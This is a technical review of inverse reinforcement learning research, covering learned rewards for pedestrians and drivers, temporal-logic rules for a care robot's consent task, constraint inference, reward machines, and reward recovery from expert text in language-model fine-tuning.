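The researchers withheld 8 of the 40 shared road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios from training, then tested how well each model predicted what people did in them. Accuracy is the share of steps at which the model's most probable action was the one the person took.

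| Model | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: average log-probability | Drivers: accuracy | Drivers: average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | −0.95 | 0.794 | −0.62 |
| Depth varies by situation | 0.647 | −1.58 | 0.718 | −1.51 |
| Depth fixed within an episode | 0.617 | −1.66 | 0.675 | −1.74 |
| One depth | 0.610 | −2.11 | 0.654 | −2.68 |
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | −15.67 | 0.629 | −4.42 |
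| GAIL | 0.460 | −14.22 | 0.611 | −5.76 |

The new method raised AIRL's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.647 for pedestrians and from 0.629 to 0.718 for drivers. Varying the depth by situation accounts for only part of the gain. For pedestrians, a single policy with a depth of five steps reached 0.610. In one training run for drivers, standard AIRL scored 0.624, an equal mixture of the four policies scored 0.688, and the router raised this to 0.720. The equal mixture is a useful comparison because, unlike standard AIRL, the router learns directly from people's actions.

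These improvements are over a weak baseline. The new method's average log-probability is only slightly better than the −1.61 of a model that gives each of the five actions a probability of 20%. Standard AIRL is far worse because it gives almost no probability to some of the actions that people took. The drivers did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would match behaviour cloning's accuracy and beat every method that learns a reward.

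Behaviour cloning, which learns no reward, also predicted pedestrians best. Its advantage was smaller when the models had to act rather than predict. Participants got across in 52% of held-out episodes. Cloned policies succeeded 14 percentage points less often than participants, policies with varying depth 8 points more often, and standard AIRL policies 27 points more often. The methods that learn a reward had the extra reward for getting across, which may have helped raise their success rates.

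### Changing the seed and the settings

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training a neural network, such as its initial weights. Researchers can repeat the training with other seeds to see how much these choices matter.

Gleave and Habryka did this in 2018 with a simpler method, which used maximum causal entropy and a separate reward for each square of a 9 × 9 grid. The method learned three related rewards together, for agents that liked silver, gold or both, with a penalty that pulled the rewards towards their average. They tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with five seeds each. With few demonstrations, the middle weight did best, and results at the other two varied a lot between seeds. They suspect that a strong penalty makes the result depend too much on which demonstrations happened to come from the other agents. With 20 demonstrations, all three weights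 gave nearly optimal policies.

That test measured the behaviour that a reward produces, whereas Kim and colleagues compared the rewards themselves. For each participant, they calculated the correlation between two learned rewards over all five actions in the recorded situations.

| Rewards compared | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| New method and standard AIRL, same seed | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| New method, different seeds | 0.80 | 0.87 |
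| Standard AIRL, different seeds | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Earlier runs, which trained on all the pedestrian episodes, gave similar figures. The new method's rewards correlated with those of AIRL without a shaping term at 0.78 for one seed and 0.76 for another. The new method's rewards from two different seeds correlated with each other at 0.80.

A correlation of 0.80 means that one run's rewards explain 64% of the variation in the other's. The participant, the recordings and the method are the same in both runs, so the remaining 36% comes from the training procedure. Changing the method as well raises the unexplained share only to about 44%, so most of the disagreement between the two methods also appears between two runs of the new method.

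However, correlation is an imperfect measure of agreement between rewards. Like cosine similarity, it changes with shaping, and it can be high even when two rewards disagree about which action is better. Suppose an agent has two actions in each of two situations, and its choice does not affect which situation comes next. One reward gives the two actions 0 and 1 in the first situation and 10 and 11 in the second. Another gives them 1 and 0 in the first and 11 and 10 in the second. These rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but the better action under one is always the worse action under the other. A STARC distance would avoid both problems.

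The choice of depths also affects the result. When the researchers replaced the depths 2, 3, 5 and 10 with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the new rewards typically correlated with the old ones at 0.85. The participants' old and new average depths correlated at only 0.69.

The router's training length had a larger effect on the paper's finding that people whose inferred depth varies less between situations are more anxious. The correlation between this variation and anxiety was −0.08 when training stopped early, −0.30 after 500 steps and −0.34 after 10,000, while predictions of held-out actions got steadily worse. Kim and colleagues reported the 500-step result. To choose the length, they first required the router to predict better than an equal mixture, then favoured the length at which the depth measures agreed best between seeds. Agreement between seeds makes a measure more reliable, but it does not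 show that 500 steps is the right length for measuring a person's foresight.

### Agreement without a known answer

None of these comparisons can show whether a learned reward is correct, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards. The game's score is not a substitute, since a participant may also care about finishing quickly or about not seeing the pedestrian die. Two runs can also agree because they share a mistake, and these runs share the network size, the extra reward at the end of each episode, and much of the behavioural model. Kim and colleagues do not treat the learned reward as the true one or use it in a changed environment. Fu's guarantee would not cover such a use, because the learned reward depends on the action.

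One of their results suggests that training did not reach the theoretical optimum. They divided the pedestrians' situations into ten groups, according to whether the person was on a road and how close the nearest car was. The learned reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten groups, but in six of them people waited more often than they stepped forward. The researchers present this as evidence that the reward differs from the policy. However, their method has no shaping term, and without one the best discriminator's f ranks the actions in each situation by how often the expert takes them. The learned reward should therefore have favoured waiting in those six groups. The reward network has only eight hidden units, which may be too few to represent people's choices accurately.

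The learned rewards favoured stepping forward in every group, with both methods and all three seeds. Keeping only this ranking would have removed the variation between runs from the comparison, but not the conflict with what people did. A test with simulated pedestrians whose rewards are known could measure how far the learned rewards are from the true ones. Kim and colleagues ran such a test for the router and recovered the simulated pedestrians' change in depth near a car with a rank correlation of 0.90. But they kept the four policies fixed, so the test did not check the reward.

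## Logical rules instead of numbers: the care robot and consent

Kim and colleagues described each pedestrian's situation with 113 numbers about the present moment, but some goals also depend on what happened earlier. A patient who has asked a carer to stop does not repeat the request every minute, so the carer has to remember it. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) try inverse reinforcement learning on such a task and argue that a robot should infer a logical rule from the recordings instead of a reward. A logical rule has no scale or offset, so their proposal also helps to test whether numerical rewards cause the optimisation problems.

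### Six states and a missing signal

At each step the robot chooses whether to give care. The state records whether the robot gave care on the previous step, whether the patient is giving consent now, and whether the patient is withdrawing it now. The patient never gives both signals at once, so there are six possible states. Each signal has a 10% probability per step, so 80% of steps have no signal. The robot should give care exactly when the patient's last signal was consent.

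Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials. In each, a robot that followed the rule produced 30 traces of 30 steps, and a standard IRL program inferred a reward from them, with one feature for each state. The policy for the inferred reward then acted for the same number of steps. In every trial, the policy chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of its steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care when the patient wanted it.

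No reward on these six states can do better. The robot's action determines only whether the next state records care, because the patient's signals do not depend on what the robot does. The reward in the present state is the same for both actions, and the average value of the next state depends on the action but not on the present state. Whichever action is best in one state is therefore best in all six. The reward can make the robot always give care, never give care, or be indifferent, and each of these is wrong about half the time in the long run.

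Kasenberg and colleagues explain the failure differently, saying that the best policy for any Markov reward depends only on the current state, which does not contain the last signal. But the state records the robot's last action, so a robot that obeys each signal when it comes and otherwise repeats its last action follows the rule perfectly using only the six states. A reward of 1 for these actions and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal. The experiment therefore shows the limits of rewards that depend only on the state, not of all Markov rewards.

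This solution is fragile. A robot that makes one mistake repeats it until the next signal, five steps later on average. If the state did not record the last action, no Markov reward would be enough, because the robot would have to treat all steps without a signal alike and would be wrong on about 40% of all steps.

### Adding the signal to the state

If the state includes the patient's last signal, a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one works. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but reply that a designer who knows which parts of the past to record practically knows the rule already. Recording everything that might matter instead would mean treating the whole history as the state. Thirty steps of the consent task have about 2 × 10²³ possible histories, so the robot would hardly ever see the same one twice.

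The remaining option is a method that extends the state as it learns. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that their method does this, but acknowledge that others could too. For example, a recurrent neural network carries information forward from step to step, though it is harder to interpret.

They also consider the objection that their approach needs a list of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the patient is giving consent". They answer that IRL likewise needs a list of features. That is fair, but it weakens their first reply, because choosing the propositions takes foresight too. A formula can combine recorded events across time, but it cannot refer to a patient withdrawing consent by pulling an arm away unless a proposition covers this.

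### Rules about time

Kasenberg and colleagues write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". X p means that p holds at the next step, G p that it holds now and at every later step, and F p that it holds now or at some later step. p U q means that q holds eventually and p holds until then. The consent rule is

G[(consent → (X care U withdrawal)) ∧ (withdrawal → (¬X care U consent))]

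In words, each time the patient consents, the robot gives care until the patient withdraws consent, and after each withdrawal it gives none until the patient consents again.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives another reason for using this logic. A reward learned in one kitchen may fit details of that kitchen, while a rule about the order of the steps can carry over to another kitchen.

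The method plans with a rule by converting it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state at each step based on the propositions. For the consent rule, the automaton stores which signal came last. Pairing the automaton's state with the task's state gives a larger MDP whose states include the history needed to apply the rule.

Since a robot cannot always obey a rule perfectly, the method also measures how badly a trace breaks it. The violation cost is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the rule:

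violation cost = min over N of Σ γ^t for t in N

where N is any set of steps whose deletion is enough. The score of a rule is the expert's violation cost minus that of an agent that acts at random. A strongly negative score means that the expert obeys the rule much better than chance. The search looks for formulas that are both short and have a low score, and returns every formula that no other formula beats on both counts.

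The table gives some rules for the two-state task, where the expert starts in A, moves to B and stays there. A and B now also stand for the propositions "in A" and "in B", and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Rule | Length | Expert's cost | Random agent's cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (always satisfied) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F B: reach B at some point | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G B: always be in B | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
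| X G B: be in B from the next step on | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| G(A → X B): never spend two steps in a row in A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

"True" is the logical counterpart of the zero reward, and it earns no score in the comparison with a random agent. But four of the five rules fit the expert's trace perfectly, and they permit different behaviour. An agent could satisfy the last one by returning to A on every other step. Length acts as an odd regulariser here. G B and X G B have the same score, so the search prefers the shorter G B, even though the expert breaks it on the first step.

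The violation cost is also a discounted number, and the discounting has side effects. The rule "settle in B sooner or later", or F G B, has a violation cost of zero even though the random agent never settles, because one can postpone the deletions until each adds almost nothing to the cost.

### What the norm search achieved

Kasenberg and colleagues do not report running their search on the consent task. They say it could find the rule in principle but would take a long time. Their results come from 50 trials on a 4 × 4 grid, where each square had a random reward and 20% of moves went in the wrong direction. The expert maximised this reward, so there was no rule to find. A robot that followed the inferred rules often earned about as much as the expert, but the paper gives these results only as a scatter plot, without an average.

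This is useful evidence that a rule can summarise reward-driven behaviour. But it doesn't test memory, because an expert with a reward for each square doesn't need to remember anything. Kasenberg and colleagues tested IRL on a task they had designed to make it fail, and tested their own method on a task that ordinary rewards can describe.

### Searching among formulas

The consent rule has 15 symbols, not counting brackets. Its three propositions and the eight operators can form about 27 trillion formulas of that length. Kasenberg and colleagues search by genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, recombines parts of the better ones and makes random changes. The search has no gradient to follow, since replacing a single G with an F can change a formula's meaning completely. Unlike the linear programme, it does not guarantee the best available result.

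According to *ILCL* (2025), which also uses a genetic search, researchers often make the problem manageable by fixing the formula's structure, simplifying its form, discretising the search space or limiting the depth. Each restriction rules out some formulas in advance, much as choosing features rules out some rewards.

Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2023), in *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a constraint solver to search for the highest-scoring formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. Each added operator multiplies the score by 0.8, and each step of delay multiplies it by about 0.37, which favours simple formulas that hold early.

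These preferences can be unhelpful. For the expert's trace in the two-state task, the formula "in A now" scores 1, while "B at some point" scores 0.29. A negative trace that stays in A would rule out "in A now". But recordings of an expert are all positive, so someone has to supply examples of what the expert would not do.

Afzal and colleagues tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative traces for each formula. The traces, each 100 to 150 steps long, came from random walks that satisfied or broke a known formula. Within 1,000 seconds, the solver could handle an input size of only about 1,000, while a faster method that builds formulas from small pieces and discards those that never hold could handle 200,000. The mean error was 0.031 with the solver, 0.037 with the faster method and 0.112 with an older tool that also used the smaller input. The error measures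 how much the resulting behaviour differs from behaviour under the true formula, so a method can do well without finding that formula.

### Forbidden, or only unattractive

Another group of methods keeps a numerical reward and uses logic only for prohibitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) applies this idea to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator. *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025) describes the method as a loop. The program finds the best policy for the known reward and uses the expert's traces to infer something the policy does but should not. It then turns the growing list of forbidden and permitted actions into general rules, removes every action the rules forbid, and plans again.

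The result depends on the reward the researcher starts with. If the reward in the two-state task is (1, 0), the planner stays in A but the expert leaves, so the program infers that staying in A is forbidden. If the reward is (0, 1), the planner behaves like the expert and the program infers no prohibition. An observer who knows neither the reward nor the rules cannot tell a person who likes B from one who likes A but is not allowed to stay there.

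Prohibitions remove one numerical problem. If no driver made a U-turn, the maximum entropy method's penalty for U-turns grows without limit. A hard constraint sets the probability of a forbidden route to zero, which is the limit that the growing penalty approaches. It is then difficult to tell forbidden routes from merely unattractive ones.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, make this decision with a threshold. Their method looks at the states no expert visited and forbids the one whose removal makes the recorded traces most probable. It repeats this until the improvement falls below the threshold. Without a threshold it would forbid far too many states, because forbidding an unvisited state always removes alternatives to the recorded traces without ruling out any of the traces themselves.

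Suppose that three roads are equally good and the experts have used only two of them. Closing the third raises the probability of each recorded trip from 1/3 to 1/2, so the average log-probability rises by 0.41. The method therefore closes the road if the threshold is 0.05 but not if it is 0.5. Shah and colleagues tried both values, among others. They average the improvement over the traces so that the threshold does not depend on the amount of data. As a result, two trips, one on each of the used roads, count as much against the third road as 2,000 trips do.

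On a 5 × 5 grid, Shah and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. If each square counts as either allowed or forbidden, 0.027 is less than one wrong square on average. The method had this error when it treated all the experts as having the same preferences. Separating experts with different preferences lowered the error only to 0.023, so it explains little of the advantage over the older methods. The researchers also report that the method wrongly marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them.

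Lists of forbidden states are of little use when the measurements are continuous. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) instead uses a decision tree to describe the safe region as a set of boxes, each defined by a range for every feature. The rules stay readable, but the program has to fit the numerical ranges.

### Rules that conflict

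Numbers also return when two rules cannot both hold. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give each rule a weight and infer the weights from behaviour. Their example is a 3 × 3 grid where an agent starts in the bottom-left corner. One rule requires it to be always in the top-left corner, and the other requires it never to be in the square between the two. The agent minimises

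w₁ × (violation cost of the first rule) + w₂ × (violation cost of the second)

Suppose that moves always succeed and the discount factor is 0.9. The direct route passes through the bad square on step 1 and reaches the goal on step 2. A detour avoids the bad square but reaches the goal on step 4. The direct route spends two fewer steps away from the goal, which is worth (0.81 + 0.73)w₁, but incurs a penalty of 0.9w₂ for the bad square. The detour is therefore better when w₂ is more than 1.71 times w₁.

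An expert that takes the detour therefore reveals only an inequality, as the expert in the two-state task did. Kasenberg and Scheutz fix the scale by requiring the weights to add up to 1, but w₁ can still be anything from 0 to 0.37.

One can also impose a known rule while learning an ordinary reward. Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan do this by extending the maximum causal entropy method and translating the rule into mixed-integer linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These constraints make the smooth optimisation partly a discrete search.

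### Reward machines

A reward machine combines an automaton's memory with numerical rewards. It reads event labels, changes state, and gives a reward on each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to visit two offices in order and then return to where it started, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The robot's position determines the next reward only in combination with the machine's state. For the consent task, a machine that stores the last signal and gives a reward of 1 for the right action would be enough.

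Someone normally has to write the function that produces the labels. Krug and Neider replace the labels with conditions on the raw state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3. A solver then finds a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards the learner has received, so the number of states plays the same role as the length of a formula. This problem is easier than IRL because the learner sees the rewards. An observer who saw only an expert's route could not tell the rewards 1, 2 and 10 from 0, 0 and 10, since the shortest route through the three places in order is best in both cases.

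Baert's thesis also covers reward machines for robot arms. It infers the machine from demonstrations and finds the sub-goals by clustering.

### A program with tuned numbers

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the search between a language model and a numerical optimiser. Tracking software extracts the movements of points on the gripper, the object and the target from five video demonstrations. The language model writes short programs that calculate the robot's progress from these movements. Bayesian optimisation tunes each program's thresholds and weights, using earlier results to choose which values to try next. The language model then receives the best programs with their scores and revises them.

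The score rewards a program for identifying the stage of the task, for showing progress that rises over time, and for rarely giving a negative shaping reward during a demonstration. On a task where a robot inserts a peg, most of the gain came from tuning the numbers, which gave a score of 8.74 on its own, compared with 7.69 for revising the programs alone and 8.95 for doing both.

Xu and colleagues use the result only as the potential in potential shaping. A separate signal indicates whether the robot has succeeded, so the ambiguity of an expert's reward is harmless here. A good potential also speeds up learning. But the method does not infer the goal, which the success signal already provides.

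On eight simulated tasks, the programs' ranking of successful, partly successful and random attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the simulator's ranking, compared with 0.53 for the best competing method. With a neural network in place of the program, the correlation fell to 0.60, although the network tracked progress in successful attempts almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the symbolic form is necessary for new situations. The evidence for this is weak, since with the objects in new positions the program scored only 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the network.

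The results on a real robot arm are stronger. After 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg, compared with 8 and 5 for the competing method. After an hour, it unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts, which the competing method never managed. Learning the potential took between one and eight hours per task.

The demonstrations also have to be varied. On one simulated task, the ranking correlation for new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible positions. The method also assumes that progress never needs to go backwards. If a peg jams, the shaping penalises the robot for pulling it out. The best policy still includes that move, but the robot may take longer to find it.

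### From rankings back to numbers

In 2011, Weng proposed MDPs with ordinal rewards, for cases where a designer can rank outcomes but cannot say how much better one is than another. Like the ranking in the first section, this ranking does not determine how to make trade-offs, such as whether a policy that always gives a fair outcome is better than one that gives good and bad outcomes equally often. Weng therefore compares policies with a reference point, which the designer has to supply.

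A designer who can also rank gambles has more information for setting rewards. Amin and Singh used such choices to measure rewards, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem explains why this works. If someone's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, their choices maximise the average of a number assigned to each outcome. These numbers are unique apart from their scale and offset.

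Bowling and colleagues used this theorem in 2023 to work out when a reward can express a goal. They add the condition that putting the same step before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step and is never negative. A Markov reward then exists, with these factors as its discounts.

The consent rule breaks this condition if the state leaves out the last signal. When no further signals follow, a future in which the robot gives care is better than one without care after a step with consent, but worse after a step with a withdrawal. No choice of non-negative factors can produce both preferences. Including the last signal in the state removes the conflict, because the two cases then start from different states.

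Abel, Dabney and colleagues similarly proved in 2021 that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Such a task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of traces. They also gave efficient algorithms that, for a finite task, construct a suitable reward whenever one exists.

Extra memory also solves the first section's example, in which only "always stay" and "always move" were acceptable. If the state records the agent's last action, a reward of 1 for repeating that action and 0 for changing it is enough.

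## Recovering rewards from expert text in language models

The care robot needed a state that recorded the patient's last signal. A language model always has a record of what came before, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each token after reading all the text so far. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as an MDP that lacks only a reward. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written, an action is the next token, and the model is the policy. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". A special token ends the text.

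### What text makes easier and what it makes harder

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so nobody has to estimate transition probabilities, and mistakes like the one about the slippery floor cannot arise. Researchers can also choose the discount factor, and they often set it to 1, which makes a correct answer of 300,000 tokens worth as much as one of 300.

There is much less data per state, however. If the expert in the two-state task wrote down its moves as letters, the text would read ABBB and so on. The observer would see the expert choose B after A, AB and ABB, which are three different states, so twenty choices in one state would become one choice in each of twenty states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, so most states in a collection of expert texts occur only once. An expert seen once in a state looks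 perfectly consistent, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The analyst therefore has to assume that similar texts have similar rewards, and in practice a neural network determines what counts as similar.

Potential shaping can also change the reward in more ways, because every text has its own potential. For example, a reward might give 1 for the last token of a correct answer and 0 for every other token. Giving one opening token a potential of 5 adds 5 to the reward for writing it and subtracts 5 from the reward for the next token. The total reward for every complete answer stays the same, but the credit for individual tokens changes. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't prevent this, because the new text already includes the token the model chose.

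### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

The usual way to learn from expert text is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that adjusts a model to make each of the expert's tokens more probable given the text before it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning also learns a reward for every token.

Their argument uses inverse soft-Q learning, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021. This method searches for the action values Q instead of searching for a reward and solving an inner loop. At a noise level of 1, each choice of Q determines the soft values V and a soft-optimal policy with log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It also determines a reward:

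r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text after the new token. The method then maximises the average over the expert's texts of

J(Q) = Σ_t [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

The sum is the reward that the expert collects, and V(s₀) is what a soft-optimal agent would achieve, including its entropy bonus. Adding and subtracting V(s_t) in each term turns the sum into Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s₀), because the values in between cancel and a finished text has a value of 0. Therefore

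J(Q) = Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

This is exactly what fine-tuning maximises, with the model's logits (its raw scores for the tokens) as Q. The proof requires a discount factor of 1 and no extra penalty on the reward. The result is a special case of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's observation that the gap objective and the probability objective agree when outcomes are certain.

Suppose an expert writes two letters and stops, earning 0 for each A and 1 for each B. After one letter, V is log(1 + e) = 1.31, and at the start it is 2.63. The text BB earns 2, so J is 2 − 2.63 = −0.63. The expert chooses B 73% of the time at each step, so the log-probability of BB is 2 log 0.73, which is also −0.63.

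The equivalence doesn't determine the reward, though, because fine-tuning fits only the probabilities. Adding 5 to both logits in the state where the expert has already written one B doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't change the fine-tuning objective either. But the value of that state rises to 6.31, the reward for writing the first B falls from 1 to −4, and the rewards for the next letter rise from 0 and 1 to 5 and 6.

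Li and colleagues avoid estimating the values by using log π(a | s) as the reward, since it differs from r only by potential shaping. This is Rawat and Rust's "trivial estimator", computed by a network with billions of weights. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in a recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. That theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, but the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no such penalty, so the guarantee does not apply to the reward they take from the model.

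Fine-tuning can also be read as reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. *GFT* (2026) derives the same gradient this way, by reweighting the model's own samples. In the simplest version, only an exact copy of the expert's answer is rewarded, and the reward is one divided by the model's probability of writing it. If the model writes that answer once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1,000. The same training run is thus compatible with a reward on every token and with a reward on a single complete answer.

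### The empty answer

A probability is never more than 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and each further token lowers the total log-probability or leaves it unchanged. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total of −10.5, while stopping immediately, with a probability of 1%, has a total of −4.6. A planner that maximises the total would therefore stop immediately instead of writing the answer.

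This defect comes from a change of behavioural model, not from the use of numbers, since a ranking of complete texts by probability would have it too. Fine-tuning treats the expert as soft-optimal. A soft-optimal agent with the reward log π would reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly, including its long answers, so further training would gain nothing. An agent that only maximises the reward instead looks for the single most probable text, which is often short.

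Li and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

reward = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

A token now gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. For example, if its probability rose from 80% to 90%, the reward is 0.12.

The researchers say that this cancels the length bias, but it does so only approximately. The difference, averaged over the final model's own choices, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so extra tokens now tend to raise the total. The baseline also changes which answers score best. The new reward measures the proportional change in an answer's probability during the second half of fine-tuning, rather than how much the expert prefers that answer. Suppose the second half raises a common answer from 50% to 60%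 and a rare one from 1% to 4%. The rare answer gets a reward of 1.39 and the common one 0.18, although the model has learned that the expert prefers the common one by 15 to 1.

The paper bounds the damage from using such a proxy. The gain in true reward is at least the gain in the proxy minus 2H times the largest error in any token's reward, where H is the maximum answer length in tokens. For answers of up to 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token means the true gain could be about 20 less than the proxy gain.

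### What the further training gains

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts with demonstration answers, then trained them further on the same prompts. In this second stage, the models wrote their own answers, and each token was credited with the rewards from that point to the end of the answer. GPT-4o compared each model's answers after the second stage with its answers after the first, and a tie counted as half a win. The table shows the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

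| Model | Full method | Whole reward paid at the end | Value terms put back | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 48.1% |

Across this and two other sets of prompts, the full method won between 55% and 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Without the baseline, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, so training on the raw log-probabilities made most of the models worse. The improvement therefore depends on the baseline as well as the equivalence theorem. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, some of the improvement may also come from length.

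Rewarding each token separately helped a lot with Mistral but added only 0.6 to 2.2 points for the other three models in the table. The halfway checkpoint worked best, because an earlier one gave noisier rewards and a later one was too similar to the final model to give much signal.

The paper illustrates the token rewards with an arithmetic problem about overtime pay. When the researchers changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2, the reward dropped sharply at the incorrect digit. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the equivalence gives no reason to expect the drop at the error, since reward shaping can move it.

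### A reward for reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the reward with a separate network. Their method, R-AIRL, appeared at ICML in 2026 and adapts adversarial training to worked solutions. A critic assigns each token in a solution a probability D of belonging to good reasoning, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL.

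A critic trained only to separate the expert's solutions from the model's could do so by style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore label a model's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and corrupted copies of the expert's. For the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, a program flips arithmetic signs, alters numbers, or swaps the final answer with an intermediate result. For MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions), ChatGPT writes plausible arguments for wrong answers.

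The agreement rule matters more than the corruptions. In a test on GSM8K with a smaller model, accuracy was 31% without the rule and 56% with it, and adding corruptions left it between 56% and 58%. The corruptions mainly made the critic better at choosing between solutions. On these tasks, agreeing with the expert means being correct whenever the expert is correct, so the critic learns from something close to correctness labels, although the researchers present the method as needing no external check of correctness. They also used validation accuracy to choose which version of each trained model to keep, for fine-tuning as well as for R-AIRL.

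For each prompt, the model writes eight solutions. The algorithm averages the token rewards in each solution, then subtracts the group's mean from each average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 or adding a constant therefore has practically no effect, which removes two of the usual freedoms of numerical rewards. Shaping can still matter because its effect on the average depends on the solution's length. A potential of 10 at the prompt subtracts 10 from every solution's total, which lowers the average by 1 in a ten-token solution and by 0.1 in a hundred-token one.

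The researchers tried applying the critic's score to the last token only, to every 15th token, and to every token. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each trained model answered correctly at the first attempt. The last column is for models trained with a direct check of the final answer.

| Task and model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, every 15th token | Answer check |
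|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 82.8 |
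| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases and loses with Llama on MMLU-Pro and MedReason. The answer check beats both in all nine. R-AIRL's gains over fine-tuning are large only on GSM8K. Elsewhere they are at most 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training. All three models had already learned to follow instructions, so the gap on GSM8K could partly reflect harm from fine-tuning on short human solutions.

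Scoring every token was the least reliable option, leaving Qwen2.5-7B with 38.4% on GSM8K, far below fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues explain that each token the critic misjudges adds noise to the reward. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. This problem comes from the algorithm, since a single score at the end worked well on the same data.

### Choosing solutions and finding mistakes

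A learned reward can also choose among finished solutions. The model writes 16 solutions, and the critic picks the one with the highest average reward. This improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 points. The largest gain was for the badly trained model, which rose from 38.4% to 55.7% on GSM8K, still well below the 70.1% from fine-tuning. The best R-AIRL version of the same model gained 3 points, from 85.8% to 88.8%.

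Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is a stronger baseline. With 16 solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, voting gained 15.6 points and the critic gained 8.3 to 11.3. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores gained at most 16.4. With only two solutions, voting gained 0.3 points and the critic about 6, so the reward is most useful when there are too few solutions for a meaningful vote. Critics trained on one task also helped choose solutions for the other tasks.

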